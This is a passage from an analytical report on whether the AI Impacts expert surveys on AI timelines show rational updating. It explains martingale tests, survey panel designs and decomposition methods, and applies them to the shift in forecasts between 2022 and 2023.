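# Testing rational updating with repeated surveys of different experts

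## What rational updating means and how the expert surveys are built

AI Impacts, a research group, runs a recurring survey of AI researchers called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Its best-known question is when machines will be able to do everything that human workers do. In the summer of 2022, the respondents' combined forecast gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2060. In October 2023, the date was 2047, 13 years earlier. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

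AI researchers may have changed their minds after seeing ChatGPT, but we can't infer this from the two numbers, because most respondents to the second survey didn't take part in the first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Even if all 738 had returned, nearly three quarters of the 2023 respondents would have been new.

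Even if many researchers did change their minds, it would still be unclear whether they did so rationally. The year's news may have justified a much earlier date, or they may have been slow to recognize something they could have worked out in 2022. To distinguish these cases, we need a standard for rational changes in a forecast, and the basic standard applies to one person at a time.

### One forecaster and one event

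Take a forecaster who is thinking about a fixed event, say human-level AI by the end of 2050. She gives it 40% today. Next year a laboratory will publish the results of a large experiment. She thinks there is a 25% chance that the results will be impressive, in which case she would go up to 70%. Otherwise she would go down to 30%. The average of the probabilities she expects to hold next year, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, comes to

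0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 17.5% + 22.5% = 40%,

which is what she believes now. It has to be. Write H for the event and E for impressive results. H can come about either with E or without it, so

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

The left side is today's probability and the right side is the average of the later ones. Yudkowsky (2007) called this rule "conservation of expected evidence." Economists and statisticians say that a rational forecaster's probability is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given what she knows now, equals its present value. In this report, rational updating means changing a probability only in response to new information, so that the forecaster cannot predict the direction of the average change.

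She would break the rule if she still said 40% today and still planned to move to 70% after impressive results and 30% otherwise, but thought impressive results were 75% likely. The average of her future probabilities would then be 60%, so her answer of 40% would leave out some of what she already believes.

This happens to people who think about AI professionally. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a 5% probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 and a 65% probability that the relevant kind of advanced system would exist by then. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) later noticed that these figures implied a risk of only about 8% once such systems had arrived. He expected that when he actually faced them, he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk would suggest. If he trusted that future reaction, his 5% was already too low when he wrote it.

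### Large revisions and predictable revisions

Under the rule, a rational person can often guess the direction of her next revision (the change in one person's forecast of the same event between two dates), but the average change she expects must be zero. The forecaster in the first example thinks her forecast is three times as likely to go down as up. In a more extreme example from Carlsmith, someone who is 99% sure who won an election is also 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will make her surer. Her expected change is still zero, because a 99% chance of gaining one percentage point balances a 1% chance of losing 99.

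The rule also allows big revisions, such as going from 40% to 70% in a week, if the news is informative and unexpected enough. But it limits how often they can happen. Since a probability can't fall below zero, a forecaster should give at most a 50% chance that her probability will ever double, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever grow tenfold. Someone who puts an event at 1% should be at least 90% sure that she will never reach 10%.

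Several revisions in the same direction are also compatible with rationality. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes a politician who wins an election only by getting through the remaining three weeks without a gaffe. If the chance of a gaffe is even each week, a rational observer starts at 12.5% and moves to 25%, then 50%, then 100% as each week passes without one. She has revised upward three times in a row without making a mistake. Across many such politicians, though, her forecast would fall to zero for seven in eight. If her forecasts rose on average, something would be wrong with them.

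Augenblick and Rabin use the same property to derive a test that requires no opinion about what any piece of news should have meant. They measure a forecaster's movement as the sum of the squared changes in her probability, and her uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is her probability. Uncertainty is highest at 50% and zero at certainty. For a rational forecaster, expected movement must equal the expected fall in uncertainty. For example, before two fair coins are flipped one after the other, the chance of two heads is 1/4, so uncertainty starts at 3/16 and ends at zero. Half the time the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero, and movement is 1/16. The other half of the time the probability rises to 1/2 before going to zero or one, and movement is 5/16. Average movement is therefore 3/16, equal to the fall in uncertainty. People who keep swinging back and forth without getting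 any surer will tend to fail the test.

For AI forecasts, it matters that the average in the rule is calculated from the forecaster's own probabilities. The woman at 40%, for example, gives impressive results a 25% chance. If a better-informed observer knows the true chance is 75%, he can predict that her forecast will rise by 20 points on average. Her beliefs are coherent, but she is wrong about the state of the field. A revision that looks predictable from outside may therefore come from a bad starting estimate rather than bad updating, and a single event provides little evidence of which it was.

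### Cross-sections, panels and rotating panels

All these checks require one person's probability for the same event at two or more dates. A survey provides this only if the organisers ask the same people again.

In a repeated cross-section, such as the European Social Survey, researchers ask a newly drawn sample the same questions in every round. This design is good for learning where a population stands at each date, but it cannot show how any one person's answer changed. In a panel, researchers return to the same people each time, so they can measure how much each person's answer changed. In a rotating panel, they replace part of the membership each round and question the rest again. *The choice between a panel and cohort study design* treats the rotating panel as a hybrid of the other two designs and gives the European Labour Force Survey as an example. Participants in that survey typically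 answer several times within a fairly short span, often a year, before new recruits replace them.

An unemployment rate, for example, can stay at 5% for two years because the same people are out of work throughout, or because some people found jobs while others lost them. Two cross-sections would look the same in either case, but a panel would show which had happened.

### How ESPAI works

ESPAI is a repeated cross-section. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost identical questions. The organisers find potential respondents through their publications. For the 2023 round, they collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published the year before in any of six leading outlets: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people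 and wrote to them all, offering $50 and describing the subject only as the future of AI progress. The 2022 round drew on only NeurIPS and ICML.

A researcher who publishes every year can answer in more than one round. Grace and colleagues say that many researchers have taken the survey before, but they compare the rounds as whole samples and do not follow individuals across them.

Two of the questions concern machines that can do all human work. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, to consider what is feasible whether or not anyone adopts it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. The other question concerns full automation of labor (FAOL),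 the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Before estimating that date, respondents consider four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name an occupation they think will be among the last to be automated. Each respondent is randomly assigned one of the two questions. In 2023 the organisers had 1,714 usable answers on HLMI, the subject of the 13-year move, and 774 on FAOL.

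Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two formats that the organisers assign at random. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the organisers set the probabilities at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the respondent says how many years it will take to reach each. In the fixed-years framing, the organisers set the horizons and the respondent gives the probabilities. The horizons are 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, and 10, 20 and 50 years for the other milestones. This difference began as a mistake in an earlier round, and the organisers kept it for consistency.

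These horizons run from the date of the survey, so the same wording refers to different events in different years. "Within ten years" meant by 2032 to someone answering in 2022, and by 2033 to someone answering a year later. Even if the same person answered both times, her two raw probabilities would not be directly comparable. To study how her view changed, one would have to work out from each set of answers what she thought about the same calendar year.

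### From three answers to a "median year"

To get a probability for every year from a few points, the organisers fit a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale. These generally can't make a curve pass through three points exactly, so the fitted curve is a smooth approximation to the person's answers. In cumulative form, the curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100% for everybody, including those who doubt that HLMI will ever come. In the 2023 data, the organisers replaced answers such as "never" with 100 million years.

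For each year, they then take the mean of all the respondents' fitted probabilities, which produces the curve that AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls the aggregate forecast. The headline year is the year this curve reaches 50%. People often call it the median year, and it is the median of the averaged distribution, not the middle respondent's answer.

Suppose Ann reaches 50% in 2033, Ben in 2040 and Carla in 2120. The middle respondent's year is 2040, but the average probability that year is only 45%, because Ann is at 80%, Ben at 50% and Carla at 5%. The average reaches 50% in 2044, when they are at 88%, 56% and 6%, so the headline would be 2044.

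A median year is also hard to test against the martingale rule for rational updating, even when it comes from one person, because the rule covers probabilities of fixed events and does not carry over to median dates. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that HLMI arrives in 2040 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2080, and she will learn next year which it is. Her median year is now 2040. Next year it will stay there with 60% probability and move to 2080 with 40% probability, so on average she expects it to be 2056. She is rational even though she can foresee an average move of 16 years. Her probability of HLMI by 2050 does follow the rule, since it is 60% now and will become either 100% or zero, with an average of 60%.

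Using her average expected date instead of the median would restore the rule, but it would not make swings in the date much easier to judge. Augenblick and Rabin prove that when people report only the expected value of some open-ended quantity, any sequence of reports, however jumpy, could be rational, because some pattern of incoming news would make it likely. Probabilities lie between zero and one, so a movement can be judged too large relative to that range, but dates have no fixed range. The 13-year shift would be easier to interpret if it were expressed as a change in the probability of HLMI by some fixed year.

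The headline year also depends on who answers the survey. Suppose that in the next round Ann and Ben repeat their curves exactly, while Carla raises her probability for 2040 from 5% to 20%. The average for 2040 is now 50%, so the headline moves from 2044 to 2040 because one person revised her forecast. Suppose instead that Carla doesn't respond, and Dan, who has believed 20% all along, answers in her place. The headline moves by the same four years, even though nobody has changed their mind.

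## What theory says a group's forecast can reveal about its members

To separate the effect of Carla's revision from that of Dan's arrival, we need to know who answered in both rounds. We also need to use the group's mean probability for a fixed calendar year, because a change in the headline year doesn't split neatly into these two effects. With this information, we can calculate each effect in one line of arithmetic.

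### Splitting a shift into revisions and replacements

Call the people who answer both rounds stayers, those who answer only the first leavers, and those who answer only the second joiners. Let S₁ and S₂ be the stayers' mean probabilities in the two rounds, L₁ the leavers' mean in the first round, and J₂ the joiners' mean in the second. Leavers make up a share l of the first sample, and joiners make up a share j of the second. The shift, meaning the change in the survey's mean between the rounds, is then

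shift = (S₂ − S₁) + j × (J₂ − S₂) + l × (S₁ − L₁).

The first term is the average revision of the stayers. The other two add up to the composition effect, the part of the shift in the mean that comes from different people answering. They raise the mean if the joiners' forecasts are higher than the stayers', or if the leavers' forecasts were lower.

Suppose 100 people answer the first round, 400 answer the second, and 50 of them answer both. Then l is 50% and j is 87.5%. The stayers go from 30% to 35%, the leavers had said 20%, and the joiners say 45%. The survey's mean rises from 25% to 43.75%, and the shift of 18.75 points splits into

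5 + 0.875 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 + 8.75 + 5.

The people whose answers we can compare moved by 5 points, though the two means alone could suggest that the typical expert moved by almost 19.

The split is exact, but the joiners' term is ambiguous. The joiners might have said 40% a year earlier and risen by 5 points, as the stayers did, in which case they were already more confident about AI than the stayers. Or they might have started at 30%, the same as the stayers, and risen by 15 points, in which case much of the "composition effect" consists of revisions that nobody observed.

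If both rounds were random samples of one unchanging population, and everybody replied, the composition effect would be zero on average, and the shift would estimate the population's average revision without matching. ESPAI doesn't meet these conditions, because the pool of recent authors changes from round to round and not everyone in it replies.

Economists face the same problem with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American panel whose membership changes. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011), in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts by a panel*, warn against treating its aggregate series as a record of changing expectations, because the series mixes changes in people's forecasts with changes in membership. They recommend following individual forecasters. For researchers who still want an average, they suggest calculating it for a sub-panel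 with fixed membership, which sets j and l to zero.

### Different histories behind the same answers

Even the stayers' average revision leaves a lot open. Suppose four people answer 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% in one round, and the answers in the next round are 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. Without names attached, there are 24 ways to pair the first set with the second. Three of them look like this:

| First answer | Everyone rises | One person rises | Views cross over |
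|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 40% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 30% |

The average revision is 10 points in each column. In the first, all four people make the same modest revision. In the second, one person triples her probability and the other three don't change theirs. In the third, the most sceptical and most confident people swap places. If the person at 20% drops out and a newcomer at 60% joins, the answers are again the same, but nobody has revised anything. The formula then gives 0 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.25 × 20 = 10 points, all due to the change in the group's composition.

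These histories would give very different results in Augenblick and Rabin's test, which compares movement with uncertainty. Two anonymous surveys are enough to calculate uncertainty, which totals 0.86 across the four people in the first round and 0.94 in the second. Movement, the sum of squared changes, depends on who gave which answer. It is 0.04 if everyone's forecast rises by 10 points, 0.16 if one person's rises by 40, and 0.24 if the views cross over.

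Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, worries that theorists will keep producing models of how people form expectations without data to choose among them. He urges researchers to measure how people revise their expectations after shocks they didn't anticipate. Two cross-sections, one taken before a shock and one after, can at best provide the average of those revisions.

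### Why a median can drift when everyone is rational

The median answer is a poor choice for studying updating, although many surveys report it because a few extreme answers can't distort it.

Suppose three people each give an event a 40% chance. By the next round each will independently have moved either to 50%, with probability 0.8, or to zero, with probability 0.2. All three are rational, since 0.8 × 50% is 40%, and the group's expected mean stays at 40% as well. The median, however, will be 50% whenever at least two of the three go up. The chance of that is

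0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896,

so the expected median is 0.896 × 50% = 44.8%. Anyone could predict an average rise of almost 5 points in the median, although nobody's own forecast has a predictable average change.

In a large group the drift can reach 10 points. Suppose each person's news depends on whether the event will happen, and is otherwise independent across people. If the event will happen, everyone moves to 50%, because nobody can find evidence that rules it out. If it won't, about two thirds of the group move to 50% and a third drop to zero. The median ends at 50% either way. The mean ends at 50% in the first case and about 33% in the second, which averages to 40% again when weighted by the 40% and 60% chances of the two cases. The median drifts because it doesn't depend on how far the minority fell.

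A steadily rising median doesn't show that a group has been slow to learn. ESPAI's aggregate curve avoids this problem for any fixed calendar year because it is a mean of probabilities. But even the mean forecast of rational people with different private information can react too little to the news as a whole.

Other transformations of a probability can drift too. A comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, an analysis of a forecasting website, points out that a rational forecaster's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), are generally not a martingale even though her probability is. A forecaster at 20% might have a one-in-three chance of moving to 50% and a two-in-three chance of moving to 5%. Her expected probability is still 20%, but her expected log-odds fall from −1.39 to −1.96, which corresponds to a probability of about 12%.

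The martingale rule for probabilities rests on the law of iterated expectations, by which today's expectation of tomorrow's expectation equals today's expectation. *Conditional quantiles* (de Castro, Costa and colleagues, 2023) shows that the law does not extend to quantiles in general and identifies the quantities for which it still holds. The median is a quantile, so one person's median arrival year can also drift, as it did for the forecaster who was torn between 2040 and 2080.

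The headline year of a whole group can drift for a related reason. Suppose the averaged curve gives HLMI a 45% chance by 2042, 50% by 2048 and 55% by 2060, flattening as it rises, as such curves often do. Next year's news is equally likely to raise or lower this whole stretch by 5 points, so the probability for each of these years is a martingale. Good news would move the headline year to 2042, and bad news would move it to 2060. The average of the two is 2051, three years later than the present headline year. Median dates also tend to slip later when there is no news, because each year that passes without HLMI rules out the earliest dates. Both effects push the headline year later, whereas ESPAI's moved earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

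### What two unlinked samples can test

When researchers cannot match respondents across the two rounds, they can still compare the full distribution of answers in each. *Strassen's theorem for biased convex order* (2025) gives the standard form of the relevant theorem, which Volker Strassen published in 1965: a martingale can start with one distribution and end with another if and only if the two are in convex order. Two distributions are in convex order when every convex function (one whose graph curves upward, such as x²) has at least as high an average under the later distribution as under the earlier one.

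Equivalently, the later distribution must be a mean-preserving spread of the earlier one, which means we could produce it by replacing each earlier answer with a gamble whose average is that answer. Rational updating fits this description because a rational forecaster expects their later answer to equal, on average, their current one.

Suppose everyone starts at 40%, and later half the group is at 20% and half at 60%. This passes because the mean is still 40%, and when everyone starts from the same number, the theorem requires only that the mean stay the same. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2020) gives the corresponding result for one person, whose possible later beliefs can have any distribution that averages to her present belief.

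If the order is reversed, so that half the group starts at 20% and half at 60%, and everyone is later at 40%, the mean still hasn't moved but the condition fails. The people who started at 20% should still average 20%, yet nobody is now below 40%. The formal test is to pick a threshold and calculate how far answers fall short of it on average, counting answers above it as zero. For the condition to hold, this average shortfall must not be smaller in the later round at any threshold. At a threshold of 40%, it was 10 points in the first round (20 for half the group and zero for the rest) and is zero in the second. So if people are learning from separate pieces of private news, a group whose forecasts converge on an unchanged mean is not updating rationally.

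Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because the theorem guarantees only that some rational pattern of updating fits the two distributions. For example, if half the group is at 20% and half at 60% in both rounds, the obvious explanation is that nobody moved, which would be rational. But the distributions would be the same if everyone at 20% had moved to 60% and everyone at 60% had moved to 20%, and updating that predictable would not be rational.

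It also assumes that both samples represent the same people. If the composition effect is large, the second distribution may fail the test because the organisers reached a different group. The classical theorem applies only to quantities with a finite mean. Probabilities always have one, but arrival dates may not, since a person who gives "never" any probability has no finite expected date. *Martingale representations without finite or well-defined mean* (2026) extends the theorem to such cases, though only for one quantity at a time.

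### Comparing some people's beliefs with other people's outcomes

*Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel, 2020) turns Strassen's theorem into a practical test that uses outcomes in place of a second round of beliefs. Its "rational expectations" hypothesis is that a person's stated expectation equals the true average outcome given what she knows. This is stricter than coherence because it also requires her to be right about how the world works.

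If the hypothesis holds, each outcome equals the person's expectation plus a surprise that averages zero at every level of expectation. The distribution of outcomes must therefore be a mean-preserving spread of the distribution of expectations. Checking this requires only the two distributions, so the expectations can come from one group of people and the outcomes from another.

They applied the test to American household heads in the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations. In March and July 2015, respondents said what they expected their annual earnings to be four months later. In July and November, respondents reported their current earnings. The 1,565 expectations averaged $50,592, and the 1,428 reports of earnings averaged $52,354. The difference in means was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), but the full test rejected rational expectations (p < 0.001). It also rejected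 them among respondents without a college degree (p = 0.013), but not among those with one (p = 0.13).

The full test is more powerful because it uses the whole distribution. In one theoretical example, 80% of people are rational, 10% expect too little by a fixed amount, and 10% expect too much by the same amount. The errors cancel, so a test of means cannot detect them. A test that compares variances can also miss them, because expectations may still vary less than outcomes. The full test detects the errors once they reach 1.755 times the standard deviation of the surprises.

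Matching people's expectations to their own outcomes is better still in principle, because it would expose people who swap sides. But the usual matched test, which checks whether outcomes rise one for one with stated expectations, is vulnerable to careless answers. If rational people report their expectations with any random error, the relationship flattens and the test rejects them. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues show that their unmatched test tolerates such errors, as long as the errors are no more spread out than the surprises in people's lives plus any errors in the reported outcomes. They could match only 768 people, and who drops out of a panel may depend on the outcomes themselves. A large cross-section can therefore have advantages over a small panel for this purpose.

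The test is poorly suited to AI timelines. Each worker has her own earnings, but all ESPAI respondents are forecasting the same event, the arrival of HLMI. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues also show that for a yes-or-no outcome, the conditions on spread hold automatically once the means agree, so the test only compares the average probability with how often the event occurs. For HLMI by 2050, that frequency will be either zero or 100%, so a group that averages 45% will miss it either way. The method would require forecasts of many separate milestones whose outcomes are already known.

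### Common news and too few rounds

So far we have assumed that each person has her own surprises, which average out over a large sample. But news of ChatGPT's release reached nearly everyone who answered ESPAI in 2023, and the effect of shared news doesn't average out, however many people answer.

The forecaster in the earlier example is at 40%. She sees a 25% chance of impressive results, which would take her to 70%, and she would otherwise go to 30%. Suppose everyone in a survey thinks exactly as she does and is right about those odds. They will all read the same results, so next year's mean will be either 70% or 30%. A test that required the mean to stay at 40% would reject these rational people every time. Three thousand of them rising by 30 points together would provide no more evidence about their rationality than one of them would.

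More rounds would help, but slowly. The group's revision in this example has a standard deviation of about 17 points. If people also had a bias that predictably moved them up 5 points each time, it would take about 48 revisions before the average drift was two standard errors from zero, and ESPAI's four rounds provide only three. One event couldn't supply 48 revisions. At a forecast of 40%, its uncertainty is 0.24, and by Augenblick and Rabin's rule each revision of this size reduces that by 0.03 on average, so the outcome would be known after about eight. A researcher would need at least six events, each with its own unrelated news.

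In studies of earnings, D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues deal with common shocks such as recessions by assuming a simple form for them, such as adding the same amount to everyone's outcome or multiplying all outcomes by the same factor. They estimate the shock's size from the gap between the means, remove it, and test what remains. The gap in means then no longer counts as evidence about rationality. Suppose we apply this method to the four people who went from 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% to 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. We attribute the 10-point rise to common news, subtract it, and get two identical rounds, which pass the test. They would also pass if the rise had been 2 points or 30, so the method can't help us judge the size of the rise, which is what we want to do with ESPAI.

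Assuming a uniform shock is also strong, since the same news may sway some people more than others. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues prove that if common shocks can affect people flexibly enough, practically any distribution of expectations is close to one consistent with rational expectations. In that case, no test that responds smoothly to the data can reject rationality more often for irrational groups than it wrongly does for rational ones.

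Arieli and Babichenko (2022), in *A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs*, show what an outsider could learn if the same situation came up repeatedly. Members of a group start from the same probability, receive information that may be private or shared, and update correctly. The outsider sees how many people end up with each belief, but not who they are.

In their opening example, an event has even odds and everyone ends up at either 25% or 75%. When the event is true, an average of three quarters of the group must be at 75%, because otherwise a belief of 75% wouldn't be right three quarters of the time. When it is false, the average must be one quarter. With nine people and many repetitions, rational updating can explain a record in which every count from zero to nine people at 75% is equally common, but not one in which only the counts from one to eight occur, all equally often. The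 event is false on half of the occasions, and even if those were the occasions with the lowest counts, from one to four people, the share at 75% would average 28%, which is above the required one quarter.

An outsider could detect this violation without tracking any individual, but only after learning how often each count occurs. One round gives only one count, and any single count, such as six people out of nine at 75%, is compatible with rational updating.

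### When forecasters have different ideas about what news to expect

Arieli and Babichenko assume that the group's members agree, correctly, on how likely each piece of news is. AI researchers may well disagree about this, in which case some of them must be wrong. In *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, Molavi (2021) asks what remains testable if people follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, but may be wrong about what evidence they will see.

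Molavi makes testing as easy as possible by assuming that very many people start with the same belief and receive independent news, and that the tester observes their beliefs without error. Even then, rational updating rules out almost no change in the average belief. The average later belief cannot give weight to possibilities that people initially excluded, or raise the weight of any possibility by an unlimited factor. For a yes-or-no event, any change is allowed unless people began at zero or 100%. Molavi shows that the familiar requirement, that the average later belief equals the initial one, follows only if people were right about how likely each piece of news was.

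Suppose all the respondents to a survey give a 10% chance of HLMI by 2040, and a year later they all give 60%. Each may have thought there was a 10% chance of a breakthrough like the one that came, which would raise her forecast to 60%, and a 90% chance of no such breakthrough, which would lower it to about 4.4%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two forecasts average 10%, so her original forecast was coherent. In that case, the respondents may have underrated the chance of impressive results in their field, but they made no mistake in updating.

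Molavi (2025) restates the condition in *Misspecified Bayesianism*: it is enough for the initial belief to be a mixture of the average later belief and something else. Here 10% is one sixth of 60% plus five sixths of zero. The paper identifies an exception for quantities with no upper limit, such as arrival dates. Even a mistaken Bayesian can't move to beliefs about these quantities with heavier tails than her initial ones, meaning beliefs that give far more weight to extremely distant dates, but three points on each respondent's curve reveal very little about the tails.

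Because expectations differ, knowing who gave each forecast also wouldn't settle whether people updated rationally. A panel might show that one of the four people went from 20% to 60% after ChatGPT while the other three kept their forecasts the same. She was coherent if she had given news that impressive at most a one-in-three chance. The others were coherent if they thought chatbots had no bearing on HLMI. Even the person who falls from 50% to 30% in the crossover history could have a consistent reason, such as a prior view that chatbots would draw effort away from more promising research. With a single revision from each person, a panel shows who changed their forecast and by how much, but it can't rule out that everyone updated correctly given their assumptions.

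Knowing how people expected the news to change their beliefs would narrow this down. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes how Bohren and Hauser (2023) add people's forecasts of their own later beliefs to the data and derive conditions under which the forecasts and beliefs together fit Bayes' rule. If the respondent at 10% had said in advance that she saw a 50% chance of being at 60% a year later, that possibility alone would contribute 30 points to her expected forecast. This is three times the probability she was reporting, so we could see the problem before any news arrived.

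## What the AI Impacts surveys found from round to round

ESPAI provides much less than that: one aggregate forecast for each question in each round. AI Impacts has published three rounds.

| | 2016 | June–August 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

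Going by the 50% dates for HLMI alone, opinion stood still for six years and then moved sharply. The other rows are less tidy. Between 2016 and 2022, the 10% date for HLMI moved four years later and the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Both then moved earlier, FAOL by 48 years. (In every round the FAOL date is decades after the HLMI date, although the two definitions nearly coincide.)

ESPAI also covers narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. AI Impacts used identical wording for 32 of these tasks in 2022 and 2023. The expected date moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, with an average shift of 1.0 year earlier. Grace and colleagues report that, compared with 2016, the dates for 15 of that round's 18 tasks had moved later. All four occupations in the survey had earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022, but truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson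 still had later dates than in 2016. The 2023 respondents expected HLMI 14 years sooner than the 2016 respondents had, but expected most of the narrow tasks to take longer.

AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in the AI Impacts FAQ in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but the organization's blog didn't list them in January 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review written early that year, still treats the 2023 round as the latest large expert survey, and AI Impacts doesn't appear to have published the 2024 results since.

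### What the significance tests cover

Grace and colleagues checked the two big shifts with Yuen's test, which compares the averages of two separate samples after discarding the highest and lowest answers in each. This suits ESPAI because a few respondents give enormous numbers. Using only respondents who saw the fixed-probabilities framing, they compared how many years away people put a 50% chance. The test gave p = .0001 for HLMI and p = .0052 for FAOL.

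If the two samples had come from populations with the same trimmed average, a difference as large as the one for HLMI would occur about once in 10,000 times. Chance in sampling therefore doesn't explain the shift. But the p-value can't be used to determine whether researchers changed their minds or different researchers answered. The calculation also doesn't include the year's news, so it can't be used to judge whether the news justified the change.

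The change in the 32 tasks is less certain. If we flipped 32 fair coins, we would get a split at least as uneven as 21 to 11 about 11% of the time. The paper reports a standard error of 0.18 years for the average change of 1.0 year, but a standard deviation of 2.0 years across 32 tasks would ordinarily imply a standard error of about 0.35. Even with that larger figure, the average is nearly three standard errors from zero. But both calculations treat the tasks as independent, and they aren't, because each respondent answered questions about four tasks and everyone had lived through the same year of AI progress.

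### Three rounds, two shifts

Three rounds give only two shifts per question, which is little evidence for judging how a whole profession learns. On the two main questions, the HLMI forecast moved one year earlier over six years, then 13 years earlier over about 14 months, while the FAOL forecast moved later and then earlier.

The large sample in 2023 doesn't fix this, because the effect of shared news doesn't average out across respondents. A bigger sample does reduce the error from surveying only some researchers. As Grace and colleagues point out, this is why the 2023 curve has a narrower margin of error than the 2022 curve, even though the respondents hadn't come to agree with each other. But we have still seen only once how forecasts change after a year like that one.

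Several shifts in the same direction over the next few rounds wouldn't prove much either. A rational forecaster, like the observer of the politician who had to avoid gaffes, can revise upward several times in a row, and such a run can even be likely. Suppose she gives HLMI by 2050 a 40% chance. Each year she sees an 80% chance that her probability will rise by a quarter because no serious obstacle has appeared, and a 20% chance that an obstacle will send it to zero. Three years without an obstacle would take her from 40% to 50%, 62.5% and then 78%, and the chance of this is 0.8³, or 51%. Her colleagues would see the same evidence, so a survey of perfectly rational people would record three shifts in a row towards earlier dates slightly more often than not.

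Long runs are normal for any event that does eventually happen, because its forecasters have to get from wherever they started to 100%.

### A sound response, a late correction or hype

The 2023 shift might have been a sound response to ChatGPT and to GPT-4, the stronger model that OpenAI released in March 2023. It might have been an overdue correction by people who had paid too little attention to several years of progress. Or publicity might have swayed researchers, as it did everyone else.

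The change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys looks less dramatic, and less suggestive of hype, as a change in probability than as a shift of thirteen years. The 2022 curve reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060, so by interpolation it was between 33% and 38% in 2047. The 2023 curve reached 50% in 2047. The probability of HLMI by 2047 therefore rose by about 12 to 17 percentage points.

Augenblick and Rabin's rule, that expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, gives a rough benchmark for the shift. A forecast of 35% has an uncertainty of 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23. If news reduced this evenly over the 25 years to 2047, it would fall by about 0.011 in 14 months, which corresponds to a typical revision of about 10 points. The actual shift was somewhat larger, but the news that year was unusually big, so the size of the shift is not evidence of overreaction.

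By the same calculation, the earlier period looks odd. The aggregate probability of HLMI by 2060 was about 50% in both 2016 and 2022. If news arrived at an even pace, we would expect a typical change of about 18 points, up or down, over those six years. News may arrive unevenly, and good and bad news can cancel out. Still, if either shift looks like the wrong size for its period, it is the tiny one before 2022, which fits a late correction better than hype.

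The answers to different questions also moved in proportion. The wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93, both cuts of 35%. The task dates moved 1.0 year earlier while 1.2 years passed, so the typical wait shortened by about 2.2 years, or 28% for a task that had been eight years away. A researcher who concluded that AI was progressing one and a half times as fast as she had thought would shorten every wait by a third. People who took ChatGPT as evidence about the general speed of progress would respond in roughly this way, but people who were just excited might do the same.

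If excitement had led researchers to forecast HLMI much earlier, their other answers should have become more dramatic too, and they mostly didn't. Two widely publicised open letters warned about the dangers of AI in 2023, yet the mean probability that respondents gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Both surveys asked about the argument that AI doing its own research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold, and the median respondent each time thought it about as likely as not to be right. The share who thought progress in their own area had sped up over their careers rose only from 56% to 60%, below the 67% recorded in 2016.

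Later events also count against the idea that the researchers' shift in 2023 was hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. AI experts did better than the public and superforecasters (people with exceptional records at predicting world events), but still expected too little. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. If the researchers' shift had been a passing enthusiasm, we might have expected forecasts like these to return to later dates. However, these forecasts came from people other than the surveyed researchers, and the ones Todd scored were about the near future, so experts could have expected too little from those 18 months and still expect too much by 2047.

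A sound response is harder to separate from a late correction, because the same revision can be both. Someone with an outdated picture of the field will be very surprised by ChatGPT, and so ought to revise a lot. Her revision is rational given what she believed the day before, but late compared with that of a colleague who had followed language models for years. To estimate how much of the shift was late, we need to know what the 2022 respondents thought AI could already do.

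### Forecasts of things that had already happened

The survey's narrow tasks offer some evidence on this, because AI had already done several of them. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 rounds' forecasts for 32 milestones with what AI had achieved by early 2023.

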